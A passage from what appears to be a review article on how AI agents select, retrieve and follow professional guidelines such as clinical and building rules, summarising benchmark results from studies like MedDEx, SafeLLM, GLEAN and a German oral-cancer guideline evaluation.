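Even a careful choice can go wrong if the description is inaccurate. *Skill++* (2026) reports an audit of 85 newly added skills that an agent's basic selection method had chosen. Eighteen had inaccurate descriptions, all of which overstated what the instructions covered. For example, the description of one skill for drawing charts included animation, but the skill had no instructions for it. Experts who review a skill need to check its description against its contents, because an agent decides whether to open the skill based on the description alone.

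### When the agent opens nothing

In tests with real skills, agents more often fail to open any skill than open the wrong one. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports this pattern in libraries of 10 to 30 skills, and Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, found it in much larger ones. They took 82 tasks from SkillsBench, which supplies the skills each task needs, and added randomly chosen skills that were not needed. Three open-weight models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, attempted every task three times.

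| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills that the agent opened | Runs in which it opened none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% |

The models could still recognize the right skills. When Liu and colleagues gave them the same list of 1,000 extra skills and asked them to choose without doing the task, the models picked 73.9% of the needed skills. The trouble came from choosing skills while working on the task. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills, opened the first and then failed the task.

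The content of the list mattered more than its length. On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the text about the irrelevant skills with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Telling the agents to plan their use of skills before starting raised it only to 44.6%.

Stronger models have the same problem, but it may not show in their success rates. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 30.9% of the needed skills, down from 81.3%, but its success rate on a smaller set of tasks barely changed (62.2% compared with 64.9%). A developer who checked only the finished work would not notice that the agent was opening far fewer of the skills it needed.

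The extra skills were random, so these tests don't show how often the model would choose wrongly in a repository where most entries concern the same profession. Wrong choices may be more common there because the entries resemble each other more.

Liu and colleagues added a search step before the agent starts. A model writes several queries about the task, an embedding search finds candidates, and the model picks up to five skills for the agent to see. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of needed skills that the agents opened from 27.4% to 67.1%. It also cut average tokens per run from about 1.97 million to 554,000, since the agent no longer had to process the full list of descriptions at every step. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, the agents opened 55.2% of the skills they needed.

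The drawback is that the selection happens before the agent has seen the data. A request to compare gene activity does not include the number of cells from each mouse. The agent learns that number only when it opens the file, and by then the skill with the mouse rule may no longer be on its list. Liu and colleagues suggest letting the agent revise the selection during the task, but they have not tested this.

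### Putting everything in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to give the model the whole repository every time. This way, a search can't miss the right guideline, and the agent doesn't have to decide whether to look for one. This is practical for a small collection. An average NICE guideline is roughly 13,000 tokens, slightly less than the list of descriptions in Kassis and colleagues' library.

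Putting every guideline in the model's context window stops being practical well before a repository reaches the size of a national collection. The 300 NICE guidelines contain about 2.9 million words, or close to four million tokens, but the largest context window among the models Lewis and colleagues used holds one million. All the instructions and reference documents in the skill library would fill a 200,000-token window 14.8 times over. Filling a million-token window would also cost $2 per question at the prices Lewis and colleagues used, compared with about 1.6 cents for an answer from their search system.

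| Method | What the model receives | How a relevant guideline can be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Search | About 5,000 tokens of NICE passages per question | The search ranks it too low, or returns the advice without a condition from elsewhere in the document |
| Staged loading | 14,246 tokens of descriptions, plus about 2,900 for each skill it opens | The agent doesn't open it |
| Everything | The full text of every guideline | The model overlooks it among the rest |

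The last of these risks remains even when everything fits. In an experiment described in the next section, supplying all nine guidelines at once made results worse. Search has one clear advantage over staged loading, because the developer can make it run every time. Staged loading relies on the agent to open the right skill, which it may not do if it fails to detect that it is about to make a mistake.

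A repository can use different methods for different entries. The mouse rule takes up about 30 tokens and applies to a large share of animal experiments, so a laboratory could keep it in the prompt at all times and leave the details of each statistical test to search or a skill.

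## Getting the agent to follow the guideline

A model may have learned a guideline in training, or have its text in the context window, and still not apply it to a relevant case.

### Recognizing a recommendation and applying it

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They collected 3,418 clinical guidelines, dating from 2015 to August 2025, from nine countries and regions and two international organizations. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from these guidelines and had a language model write a conversation around each one, in which a simulated clinician applies the recommendation.

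In the detection task, the model reads the whole conversation, identifies the recommendation and names the guideline it comes from. In the adherence task, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and the model writes the next reply. Another language model grades the answers. The eight tested models came out between April 2024 and August 2025.

| Model | Identified the recommendation | Named the guideline | Applied the recommendation |
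|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

All eight models identified recommendations much more often than they applied them. The gap was wider for the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could kill or severely harm a patient within days. Every model identified these more often than the full set but applied them less often. GPT-5 applied 61.3% of them and Llama 3 8B only 16.7%.

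Tan and colleagues treat detection as a sign that a model knows the guideline. But the recommendation is already in the conversation, so a careful reader with no medical training could often pick it out. The adherence task also credits only one recommendation, even when a good clinician might reasonably have said something else first. So the difference between the two columns probably overstates the gap between knowing the guideline and applying it. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-5 identified slightly fewer recommendations than GPT-4o but applied many more, which suggests that recognizing advice and acting on it are at least partly separate abilities.

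Fifty-six clinicians checked samples of the material. They found nearly all the extracted information correct and judged over 99% of the conversations at least partly suitable for the two tasks. They gave full marks for clinical soundness to only 44.3% of the conversations, often because the simulated clinician had left out risks or alternative treatments. They agreed substantially with the grading model, with a kappa of 0.62 to 0.84 depending on the task. The grading model was sometimes too lenient. For example, it gave GPT-4o credit for mentioning "immunotherapy" as a possible option when the guideline recommended a specific drug, tebentafusp, for a rare eye cancer.

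GPT-5 was the newest model in this test, and later models probably do better. None of the models received the guideline's text, so their scores show the problem that a repository is meant to solve, not how well a model follows a guideline it can read.

### Following rules in the prompt

Diao, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the rules in the prompt. Their benchmark, *GUIDEBENCH*, has 1,272 tasks in seven categories, including matching products, checking summaries and solving maths problems. Each task comes with some of the 537 rules, which a language model generated from real business uses and people reviewed. Some rules contradict common sense. For example, a rule may define two products as identical when most people would call them different, and a later version of the rule may reverse the answer.

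Diao and colleagues tested 18 models from early 2025 or before. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 87.3%, followed by GPT-4o at 86.5%. When the researchers removed the rules, GPT-4o still scored 80.9%. Models could evidently solve most of the tasks without the rules, so the 86.5% score is weak evidence of how reliably GPT-4o follows them.

GPT-4o had much more room to improve on the maths tasks, where it scored 7.7% without the rules and 13.5% with them. These percentages imply only 52 maths tasks, so GPT-4o went from four correct answers to seven. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with o1 scoring 48.1% and DeepSeek-R1 65.4%. Yet o1 scored lower than GPT-4o overall, partly because it got only 73.5% on tasks that require following an audit procedure, while GPT-4o got 96.5%.

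### Following a procedure during a longer task

An agent at work has to keep to a procedure over many steps, and *Skill-Use* tests this with 79 real skills and 177 tasks. Each run gets three scores. Trigger is 1 if the agent opens the relevant skill and 0 if it doesn't. Compliance is the weighted share of the skill's required steps that the agent carried out, and Boundary is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respected. The combined score is

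Trigger × (0.7 × Compliance + 0.3 × Boundary),

so an agent that never opens the skill gets nothing, even if it happens to do the right things.

The researchers ran eight models from 2026 in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Four of the sixteen combinations show the main patterns:

| Model and harness | Opened the skill | Compliance once open | Boundary once open | Combined score |
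|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | 97.2% | 62.5% | 72.3% | 0.613 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 96.6% | 49.0% | 70.9% | 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 94.0% | 63.8% | 71.0% | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 32.4% | 58.8% | 69.9% | 0.250 |

GPT-5.5 in Claude Code had the best combined score. It nearly always opened the skill but carried out less than two thirds of the required steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed skills almost as well as GPT-5.5 when it opened them, but it usually didn't. The harness also mattered, since GPT-5.5 followed far fewer steps in Codex than in Claude Code.

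The researchers dropped any requirement that a strong model met without seeing the skill, so these figures don't mean that agents neglect a third of all good practice. The remaining steps are ones an agent is unlikely to take unless it reads and follows the instructions, and they are where a guideline has the most to add. The prohibitions seem to have been easier to respect by chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro respected 65.8% of them across all its runs, including the many in which it never opened the skill, and 69.9% in the runs where it did.

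Many software projects now have a file of standing instructions that coding agents load at the start of every session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents obey these instructions in real projects. The researchers matched 621 versions of such files with 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in 268 projects. A language model then wrote small programs to check whether each change obeyed a given instruction. The researchers accepted a program only if it passed enough test cases and agreed with at least one other program that the model had written independently.

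Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others never, and the pattern differed between agents and between types of instruction. Faulty checking programs could explain part of this split, because a faulty program may return the same verdict every time. The study also didn't test agents without the file, so an agent may have followed an instruction only because it would have worked that way anyway. Even so, a team can check which of its instructions agents never follow, then rewrite those or enforce them by other means. Compliance alone doesn't show whether such files help agents complete their tasks.

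### What each method guarantees

Developers can do more than write an instruction and hope that the model follows it. The main options differ in what they guarantee:

| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | The guideline is in the context window | The model overlooks it, misreads it or follows half of it |
| Decision tree | The model answers the guideline's questions in order, and a program records every answer | An answer is wrong |
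| Fixed rules in code | The same inputs always give the same decision | The inputs are wrong, or the rule doesn't suit the case |
| Copied guideline text | Every word of the answer is in the guideline | The answer omits something vital or includes irrelevant lines |
| Separate check | Every answer gets a score before anyone acts on it | A wrong answer gets a high score |

Plain instructions give the least assurance that the agent will follow the guideline, but an expert can write one in a minute, and it can cover situations that nobody has turned into code. The other methods take more work and are worth it mainly where mistakes would be serious.

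### Asking one question at a time

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin et al., 2026) turned three guidelines, on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer, into decision trees. A language model drafted each tree, and the researchers corrected it. Each point in a tree has a question, an action to take if the answer is yes, and the next question if the answer is no. A program moves through the tree and asks a model one question at a time about the patient, such as "Does the patient have a thunderclap headache?" When a guideline requires two of three symptoms, the model judges each symptom and the program counts them. The program logs every question and answer, so a clinician can find the question where a decision went wrong.

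The researchers tested GPT-4o on 323 invented patient notes, and it referred every patient who needed a specialist. A system that referred everyone would have done about as well, because the researchers classed the patients in all 99 back pain notes and 91 of the 96 prostate notes as needing referral. Only the headache notes included many patients who didn't need one, 30 out of 128. The reported precision of 0.82 on the headache notes implies that the system referred 21 or 22 of those 30.

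Choosing the correct action was harder. The average F1 across the possible actions was 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.44 for headache. Prostate decisions mostly depend on test results, which a model can compare with a threshold. The headache notes contain phrases like "denies neurological deficits", which the model often treated as a reason to refer. The back pain guideline distinguishes a first episode within 12 weeks from one that hasn't improved after one to six weeks, and the model sometimes confused the two.

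The tree makes such errors worse because the most urgent questions come first and a single wrong "yes" ends the process. If a model wrongly answered yes to 3% of questions (an invented figure), a patient with nothing urgent would have a 46% chance of being stopped wrongly within 20 questions, since 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46. Deng and colleagues found that the system tended to stop earlier than the correct path through the guideline would. Erring this way is safe for an individual patient, but it would fill specialists' clinics with people who don't need to be there.

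The test probably favoured the system, because another language model wrote the notes from the same trees. Real notes are messier, and if a tree had misrepresented its guideline, the notes would have contained the same mistake.

### Moving the decision into code

In a decision tree of this kind, the model still judges every condition from the full patient note. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, separate reading from deciding more strictly. Their system, MedDEx, plans treatment for lung cancer in four steps:

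1. A model reads the patient's record and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as tumor type, mutations, surgery and earlier treatment.
2. A program works out the cancer's stage from evidence that the model has extracted. The stage has three parts: T for the size and spread of the main tumor, N for lymph nodes, and M for spread to distant parts of the body.
3. The program uses the form and the stage to choose one of nine treatment scenarios, such as treatment after surgery.
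4. The model writes a plan using only the guideline text for that scenario.

One patient had a 1.8 cm tumor that surgeons had already removed, cancer in one of two nearby lymph nodes, and a mutation in the EGFR gene. MedDEx correctly staged the cancer as T1bN1M0, chose post-surgical treatment, and recommended the drug osimertinib for at least three years, as the patient's clinician had. An older agent missed the affected lymph node but still recommended osimertinib.

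The researchers tested MedDEx on 1,000 real lung cancer records in Chinese and English, using three small models with seven or eight billion parameters. A language model scored how well each plan agreed with the treating clinician's plan. With Qwen2.5-7B and the English records, MedDEx scored 57.6 out of 100, while the next best system scored 49.2, even though it had several specialist agents discuss each case. MedDEx also did better on a simple comparison of drug names, which needed no language model, with an F1 of 52.8% against 42.3% for the next best system.

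MedDEx had mixed results on two other benchmarks. On the first, it reached the guideline's conclusion in 96.3% of cases with Qwen3-8B, against 83.7% for the best alternative. It led partly because Lu and colleagues compiled its rules from the same decision trees that supplied the correct answers. On the second, a multiple-choice test, MedDEx led by only 0.3 points, but it made two model calls per question, while the runner-up made about 21.

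### What each part of MedDEx contributes

To find out which parts mattered, Lu and colleagues changed one at a time. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the English records:

| Version | Stage exactly right | Plan agreement, correct stage supplied | Plan agreement, from the record alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MedDEx | 26.9% | 65.5 | 57.6 |
| The model chooses the scenario | no change | −4.7 | −3.2 |
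| The model works out the stage | −18.8 | no change | −1.3 |
| The model gets all nine guidelines | no change | −15.7 | −12.7 |

Supplying all nine guidelines harmed the plans by far the most. The precision of the recommended drugs also fell from 73.9% to 60.3%, probably because the model was picking drugs from guidelines for other kinds of patient. Letting the model choose one scenario lowered plan scores by only 4.7 points, so these plans still scored 11 points higher than those based on all nine guidelines. Most of the benefit came from narrowing down the text, and using rules to do it added a smaller improvement. A developer who can't write rules for a whole guideline could still gain a lot by having the model select the relevant part first.

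The stage calculator had the opposite pattern. Without it, the model got the exact stage right in only 8.1% of cases, but the plans barely changed because treatment depends on a few broad distinctions. If the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body, MedDEx's rules look at mutations, previous treatment and the number of distant tumors. If surgeons have already removed a cancer that hasn't spread that far, the rules assign post-surgical treatment. For other patients, the rules check whether the N category is N3, then whether it is N2 or the tumor is T3 or T4. Mistaking T1b for T1c therefore makes the stage wrong without changing the scenario. When Lu and colleagues measured the choice of scenario directly, removing the calculator lowered agreement with the clinicians' plans only from 67.0% to 65.3%.

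The accuracy of an intermediate step can be a poor guide to its value. The calculator hardly matters for choosing a treatment, even though it seems essential when staging is judged alone. An exact stage is still useful for the patient's record and for comparing results between hospitals. Before turning part of a guideline into code, it is worth checking how often an error in that part changes what happens to the patient.

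Correct rules also need correct inputs. Even with the calculator, MedDEx got the full stage wrong in almost three quarters of cases, mainly because the model misread or missed evidence in the record. When the researchers removed the calculator, then the separate request to the model for staging evidence, and finally the form with fixed fields, agreement on the scenario fell from 67.0% to 24.7%, even though the rules that chose the scenario stayed the same. In another comparison, using the form instead of a free-text summary raised plan agreement by about nine points, and computing the stage by rules added about two.

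Lu and colleagues also tried to get the same result with better prompts. They gave the model the correct stage and a list of scenarios, and it chose the right one 38.3% of the time. Adding the guideline's own entry rules, word for word, raised this to 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference (58.3%), and adding nine worked examples lowered it to 35.4%. The program got 79.9% from the same information. With step-by-step reasoning, the model chose the right broad group of scenarios 94.2% of the time, as often as the program did. It mostly went wrong on finer distinctions within a group, which code handles well.

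These results come from very small models, and a larger one would probably need less help. Lu and colleagues had two of the strongest models available, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, draft the rules, but didn't test whether either could follow the guideline directly. If either could, the main arguments for rules would be that they cost little to run and that a person can inspect them. The researchers reviewed the rules, but no independent clinicians did.

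### Writing a program to check buildings

Building regulations are easier to turn into code than most guidelines because many of them set measurements. *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a system from a Singapore government agency, uses agents to write programs that check buildings against these regulations. An expert first draws the rule as a flowchart and labels the parts of a digital building model with the correct verdicts. One agent then plans the program, another writes it, and a third runs it and reports where its verdicts differ from the expert's. The agents repeat this up to 30 times. The finished program doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same building.

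One rule requires parking spaces to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long. The program can give five verdicts:

- pass;
- fail;
- not applicable, for example for spaces on upper floors;
- alert, when the building model has an error such as an unknown type of object;
- manual check, when a space is 10 m or more in either direction and a person should find out why.

Anand and colleagues tested ten rules on 270 labelled elements in building models that the agents had not seen, counting any element a program missed as an error. With GPT-5.5, the programs agreed with the expert on 97.6% of elements and cost $4.59 per rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which an organization can run on its own servers, reached 95.4% for about a quarter of the cost. A compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B reached only 55.6%. These percentages may be somewhat high because they are for the best program from each run, and the costs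 exclude the experts' time.

A fixed program can fail on a layout nobody expected. The parking rule doesn't say how to measure a space, so a program might use the dimensions recorded in the building model, the outline on the floor or the smallest rectangle that fits around the space. Each works for some designs and fails for others, and none of the methods the researchers compared gives the right width when a column sticks out into the space. The programs are also hundreds of lines long, so an expert who can't read code has to judge them by their results. This is fairly easy for a parking space, but an expert can't check the results for every possible building.

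### Restricting answers to the guideline's own words

When someone only needs to know what a guideline says, a developer can stop the model from rewriting it. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) number every line of a guideline and ask the model for the numbers of the relevant lines. A program then prints those lines. The model can't change "consider" to "offer" or misstate a dose, because it never writes the answer. Telling a model to copy the text exactly would not guarantee this.

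The researchers tested the method with GPT-OSS-120B on 96 questions about emergency care, using guidelines from a London hospital. Three clinicians from the team rated the answers. They compared line selection with a prompt that asked the model to copy out the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely:

| Clinicians' rating | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
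| Relevant or very relevant | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The prompt for the smallest set instructed the model to include safety-critical information, yet one answer in six had a major omission. The prompt for line selection instructed the model to include a line when in doubt, which explains the extra material and the lack of major omissions. Most of the unsafe answers in Lewis and colleagues' tests also left something out, so the longer answers are probably better for medical questions.

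Having the model select lines from the guideline works best with short documents. The London guidelines average 746 words. On national guidelines, which average 5,224 words, GPT-5 mini selected so many lines that its answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. Answers that long might save a busy doctor little time over opening the guideline. Ive and colleagues found that cutting the document down to the relevant sections first made the answers much shorter.

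Quoting a guideline exactly also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A line about a dose may depend on a heading that the model didn't select. The system picks one guideline before it looks for lines, and it is instructed to take the closest topic if none fits, so a question that no guideline covers could get an accurate quotation about a different disease. An agent that has to analyse data or write a treatment plan can't do this by quotation alone.

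### Checking the answer separately

A developer can also let the agent work freely and check the result before anyone acts on it. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, built such a check, called GLEAN, for agents that diagnose patients. It finds guidelines for the diagnosis that the agent reached. A judge model then considers each of the agent's steps and gives a probability, s, that the step agrees with the guideline. GLEAN converts each probability to log(s/(1 − s)), which is positive above 50% and negative below it, and adds up the results:

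S = Σ log(s/(1 − s)).

Suppose three steps get probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. Their values are 2.20, −0.41 and 1.39, which add up to S = 3.18. GLEAN uses past cases with known answers to fit a formula that converts S into the probability that the diagnosis is correct. If the formula were 1/(1 + e^−(0.5S − 0.5)), this diagnosis would have a 75% chance of being correct. The full system uses several guidelines and gives later steps more weight. When the estimate is uncertain, it searches for more guidelines and compares the diagnosis with the alternatives.

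Zhang and colleagues also ran the judge without any guideline on 5,000 partial records of an agent's work. Its ratings showed no statistically significant difference between correct and wrong diagnoses, but they clearly separated the two when the judge had the guideline. This is good evidence that guidelines help with checking, because the judge and the cases were the same both times.

Researchers often measure such a check by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. GLEAN scored over 0.94 for three diseases. Choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts also raised the agent's accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%, so a good check can improve results as well as flag errors. However, GLEAN needs past cases with known answers and was tested on only three diseases. It also starts with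 the guideline for the agent's own diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis could pass if the patient's symptoms fit it. The comparison with alternatives is meant to catch this.

*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) checks answers without having a judge compare them with the guideline. Thirteen oncologists spent over 130 hours tracing 121 lung cancer patients through a US guideline's decision tree. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's recommendation was right. The classifier relied mainly on how often the model gave the same answer in repeated runs and how often other models agreed with it. Its AUROC averaged 0.804 across eight models. The task and the models differ from GLEAN's, so the two scores don't show which method is better.

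Agreement between models is easy to measure, but if all the models have learned the same outdated treatment, they will agree on it with high confidence. Checking their answers against the guideline's text could catch that error.

### Which decisions to fix in advance

The usual objection to hard rules is that they can't capture judgement. Visualization experts sometimes reversed standard rules to suit the reader, and doctors depart from guidelines too. Unell and colleagues did not use patients' actual treatments as correct answers because treatment also depends on the patient's wishes, drug availability, hospital protocols and the doctor's experience. MedDEx, by contrast, was tested against clinicians' plans, so some of its apparent errors may have been correct readings of the guideline.

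A developer doesn't have to hard-code every decision. MedDEx's rules choose the scenario, but a model still reads the record and picks a treatment when the guideline allows several. ARCHER's programs can hand a case to a person, and Anand and colleagues treat that as a proper result rather than a failure. Lu and colleagues suggest using code when the procedure is already written down and someone can name and check the facts it depends on. This test seems sensible, and it would rule out code for most advice on designing a chart for a particular audience.

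I find this reply mostly convincing, but a rule can also hide a judgement.

MedDEx treats a patient with N3 disease and no distant spread as inoperable unless the patient has already had surgery. In a hospital, a surgeon who has seen the scans may make that decision. Once the rule is in code, the result looks like a calculation. The form's fields should therefore allow "unknown", as several of MedDEx's do, and a clinician should be able to see which rule led to the plan and overrule it.

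The mouse guideline can be divided in the same way. A program can compare the reported sample size with the number of treated units and stop the analysis if they differ. But it can't determine from a table of measurements whether the researcher injected each mouse or put the drug in a cage's drinking water. A model may find this information in the description of the experiment. If it isn't there, the agent has to ask the researcher.

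## Effects on answers to professional questions

A fair test of guidelines compares the same model with and without them, uses graders who don't know which answers were written with the guidelines, and takes its questions from somewhere other than the passages the system searches. If the questions come from those passages, every answer is guaranteed to be there for the system to find. Hardly any study meets all three conditions.

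Researchers break the last one most often, because the easiest way to get a question with a known answer is to rewrite a sentence from a guideline as a question. As in the NICE search test, the collection is then certain to contain the answer, probably in similar words. The answer key also defines "correct" as agreeing with that guideline, so a model that gives newer advice, or another country's advice from memory, loses marks even when the advice is sound. An open-book test can show whether a system finds and repeats what a guideline recommends, but not how often the guideline would have helped with the questions professionals actually ask.

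### Why the starting score matters

Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly from memory. With the guidelines, it corrects a share r of its wrong answers but spoils a share h of its right ones. Then

gain = r(1 − p) − hp.

If guidelines corrected 40% of a model's wrong answers (r) and made 5% of its right answers wrong (h), both invented figures, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would gain 17.5 points, one that starts at 80% would gain 4, and one that starts at 90% would lose half a point. The break-even starting accuracy is p = r/(r + h), or about 89%. The same guidelines can therefore improve one model's accuracy substantially and slightly reduce another's.

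People still quote two large gains from 2024. In one study, access to a guideline raised GPT-4 Turbo from 43% to 99% on questions about hepatitis C, and in another, GPT-4 went from 57% to 84% on oncology questions. Both models started low, and newer models usually start higher, so these figures don't predict how much newer models would gain.

A cardiology test shows the effect across many models at once. Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models*, gave 14 models 449 multiple-choice questions from an American College of Cardiology study program. Each model answered from memory and then with passages from 109 guidelines and consensus documents and 14 textbooks. These are six of the 14:

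| Model | From memory | With passages | Gain (points) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 57.5% | 32.6 | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0% | 72.6% | 23.6 | 46% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7% | 78.0% | 4.3 | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 86.0% | 9.4 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 80.9% | 84.9% | 4.0 | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9% | 88.1% | 1.2 | 9% |

Llama had the largest gain, partly because the passages stopped it from choosing option A too often, an error unrelated to cardiology. The gains for Mistral Large 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were not statistically significant.

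Starting scores don't fully explain how much each model gained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began slightly ahead of Mistral Large 2 and still gained more than twice as much. Tarabanis and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have searched better, since each wrote its own search query. Their questions are fairer than most because the researchers took them from an existing question bank behind a paywall. But the College that runs the question bank also publishes many of the guidelines in the collection, so the questions and guidelines probably agree unusually well.

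### An oral-cancer guideline, tested twice

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) ran a loose comparison and a strict one, both on the 156-page German guideline for oral cavity cancer. Two surgeons, an oncologist and a medical informatician wrote 50 questions about the guideline. Six systems answered each question three times, and three specialists in oral surgery rated the accuracy of the 900 answers from 1 to 5.

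| System | What it could consult | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT (GPT-5) | The guideline | 3.80 |
| ConsensusGPT (GPT-5) | Scientific literature | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Nothing | 2.86 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Nothing | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Nothing | 2.62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Nothing | 2.54 |

Custom GPT, the system with the guideline, scored 34% higher than the average of the other five systems, which was 2.83. The guideline may not account for the whole difference of 0.97 points, because Custom GPT ran on GPT-5 and four of the others ran on weaker models. The fifth, ConsensusGPT, also ran on GPT-5 and scored 0.30 points lower than Custom GPT, a difference that was not statistically significant. That comparison doesn't isolate the guideline's effect either, because ConsensusGPT could search the literature.

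In the second experiment, Vollmer and colleagues had the four open-weight models and GPT-5 each answer the 50 questions with and without the five best-matching guideline passages. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers' accuracy without being told which ones had used the guideline. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or that invented specifics.

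| Model | Accuracy from memory | With guideline | Gain (95% confidence interval) | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 0.94 (0.58 to 1.30) | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 0.86 (0.50 to 1.22) | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 0.72 (0.36 to 1.08) | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) | 26% → 2% |
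| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 0.30 (−0.07 to 0.66) | 28% → 4% |
| All five | | | 0.64 (0.47 to 0.80) | 42% → 4% |

The guideline helped, but by less than the first comparison suggested, and the two strongest models may not have gained any accuracy. Stronger models gained less partly because they started closer to the top of the scale. GPT-5 could gain at most 0.82 points and gained 37% of that, while Mistral could gain at most 1.60 and gained 59%. Measured this way, Mistral, the weaker model, still benefited more, but not three times as much.

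The fall in hallucinations is more impressive because it was large for every model, though its exact size is less certain. In the first round, the specialists flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers and 7.3% of Custom GPT's, which made the system with the guideline look worse. When the same specialists rated a later set of answers, they flagged about as many as Claude did. Vollmer and colleagues say that the later figures supersede the earlier ones, but a shift this large means that the specialists' idea of a hallucination had changed.

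Hiding the source of the answers also failed. After the team removed all citations, the specialists correctly guessed which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time. Their average rating for Custom GPT was 4.78 in this round, up from 3.80. Claude's ratings closely matched theirs, but this shows only that Claude used the scale in the same way. It may have shared their preference for answers that sound like a guideline.

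For this reason, the team puts most weight on measures that need no grader. The search placed the right passages among the first five 92% of the time, and the share of citations traceable to a retrieved passage rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. These results are good for anyone who wants to check an answer against its source, but they are poor evidence that the answers improved because, as the team points out, a model given no passages can only score 0% for citing them. The case for better answers still depends on Claude's grades. Those grades are more credible because the guideline shortened answers from an average of 484 words to 264, and a grader that rewards length would have marked the shorter answers down.

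DeepSeek also answered each question using the correct section of the guideline, which a person had identified. It scored 4.96 with no hallucinations, compared with 4.44 using the search and 4.08 from memory. The search produced only about 40% of the improvement over memory that the correct section did.

The team then tested 25 more questions selected from the guideline's own recommendations. The average gain rose from 0.64 to 1.11, and DeepSeek's from 0.36 to 1.24. Vollmer and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect extends to new questions. The larger gains also seem to reflect the open-book problem, since the new questions were closer to the guideline's text.

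### Searching a whole medical library

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval without a guarantee that the collection contained the answer. It used 100 questions that patients had asked on a medical consultation website and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The collection held 23.9 million research articles, 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, textbooks, a clinical reference work and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines. The guideline passages made up just over 1% of the entries, so the study tested the usual medical search system rather than a curated guideline repository.

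For each question, the team listed the facts that any adequate answer must contain, 1,924 in all. Eighteen medical experts then judged each stage separately, making 80,482 judgements in total. Nine medical students checked which of the 16 retrieved passages contained a required fact and which of those passages the models cited. Nine residents and clinical fellows checked the answers without knowing which had used the search.

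| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Required facts found in the retrieved passages | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Required facts found in the cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers without a factual error, from memory | 68.0% | 39.5% |
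| Answers without a factual error, with search | 62.0% | 38.5% |

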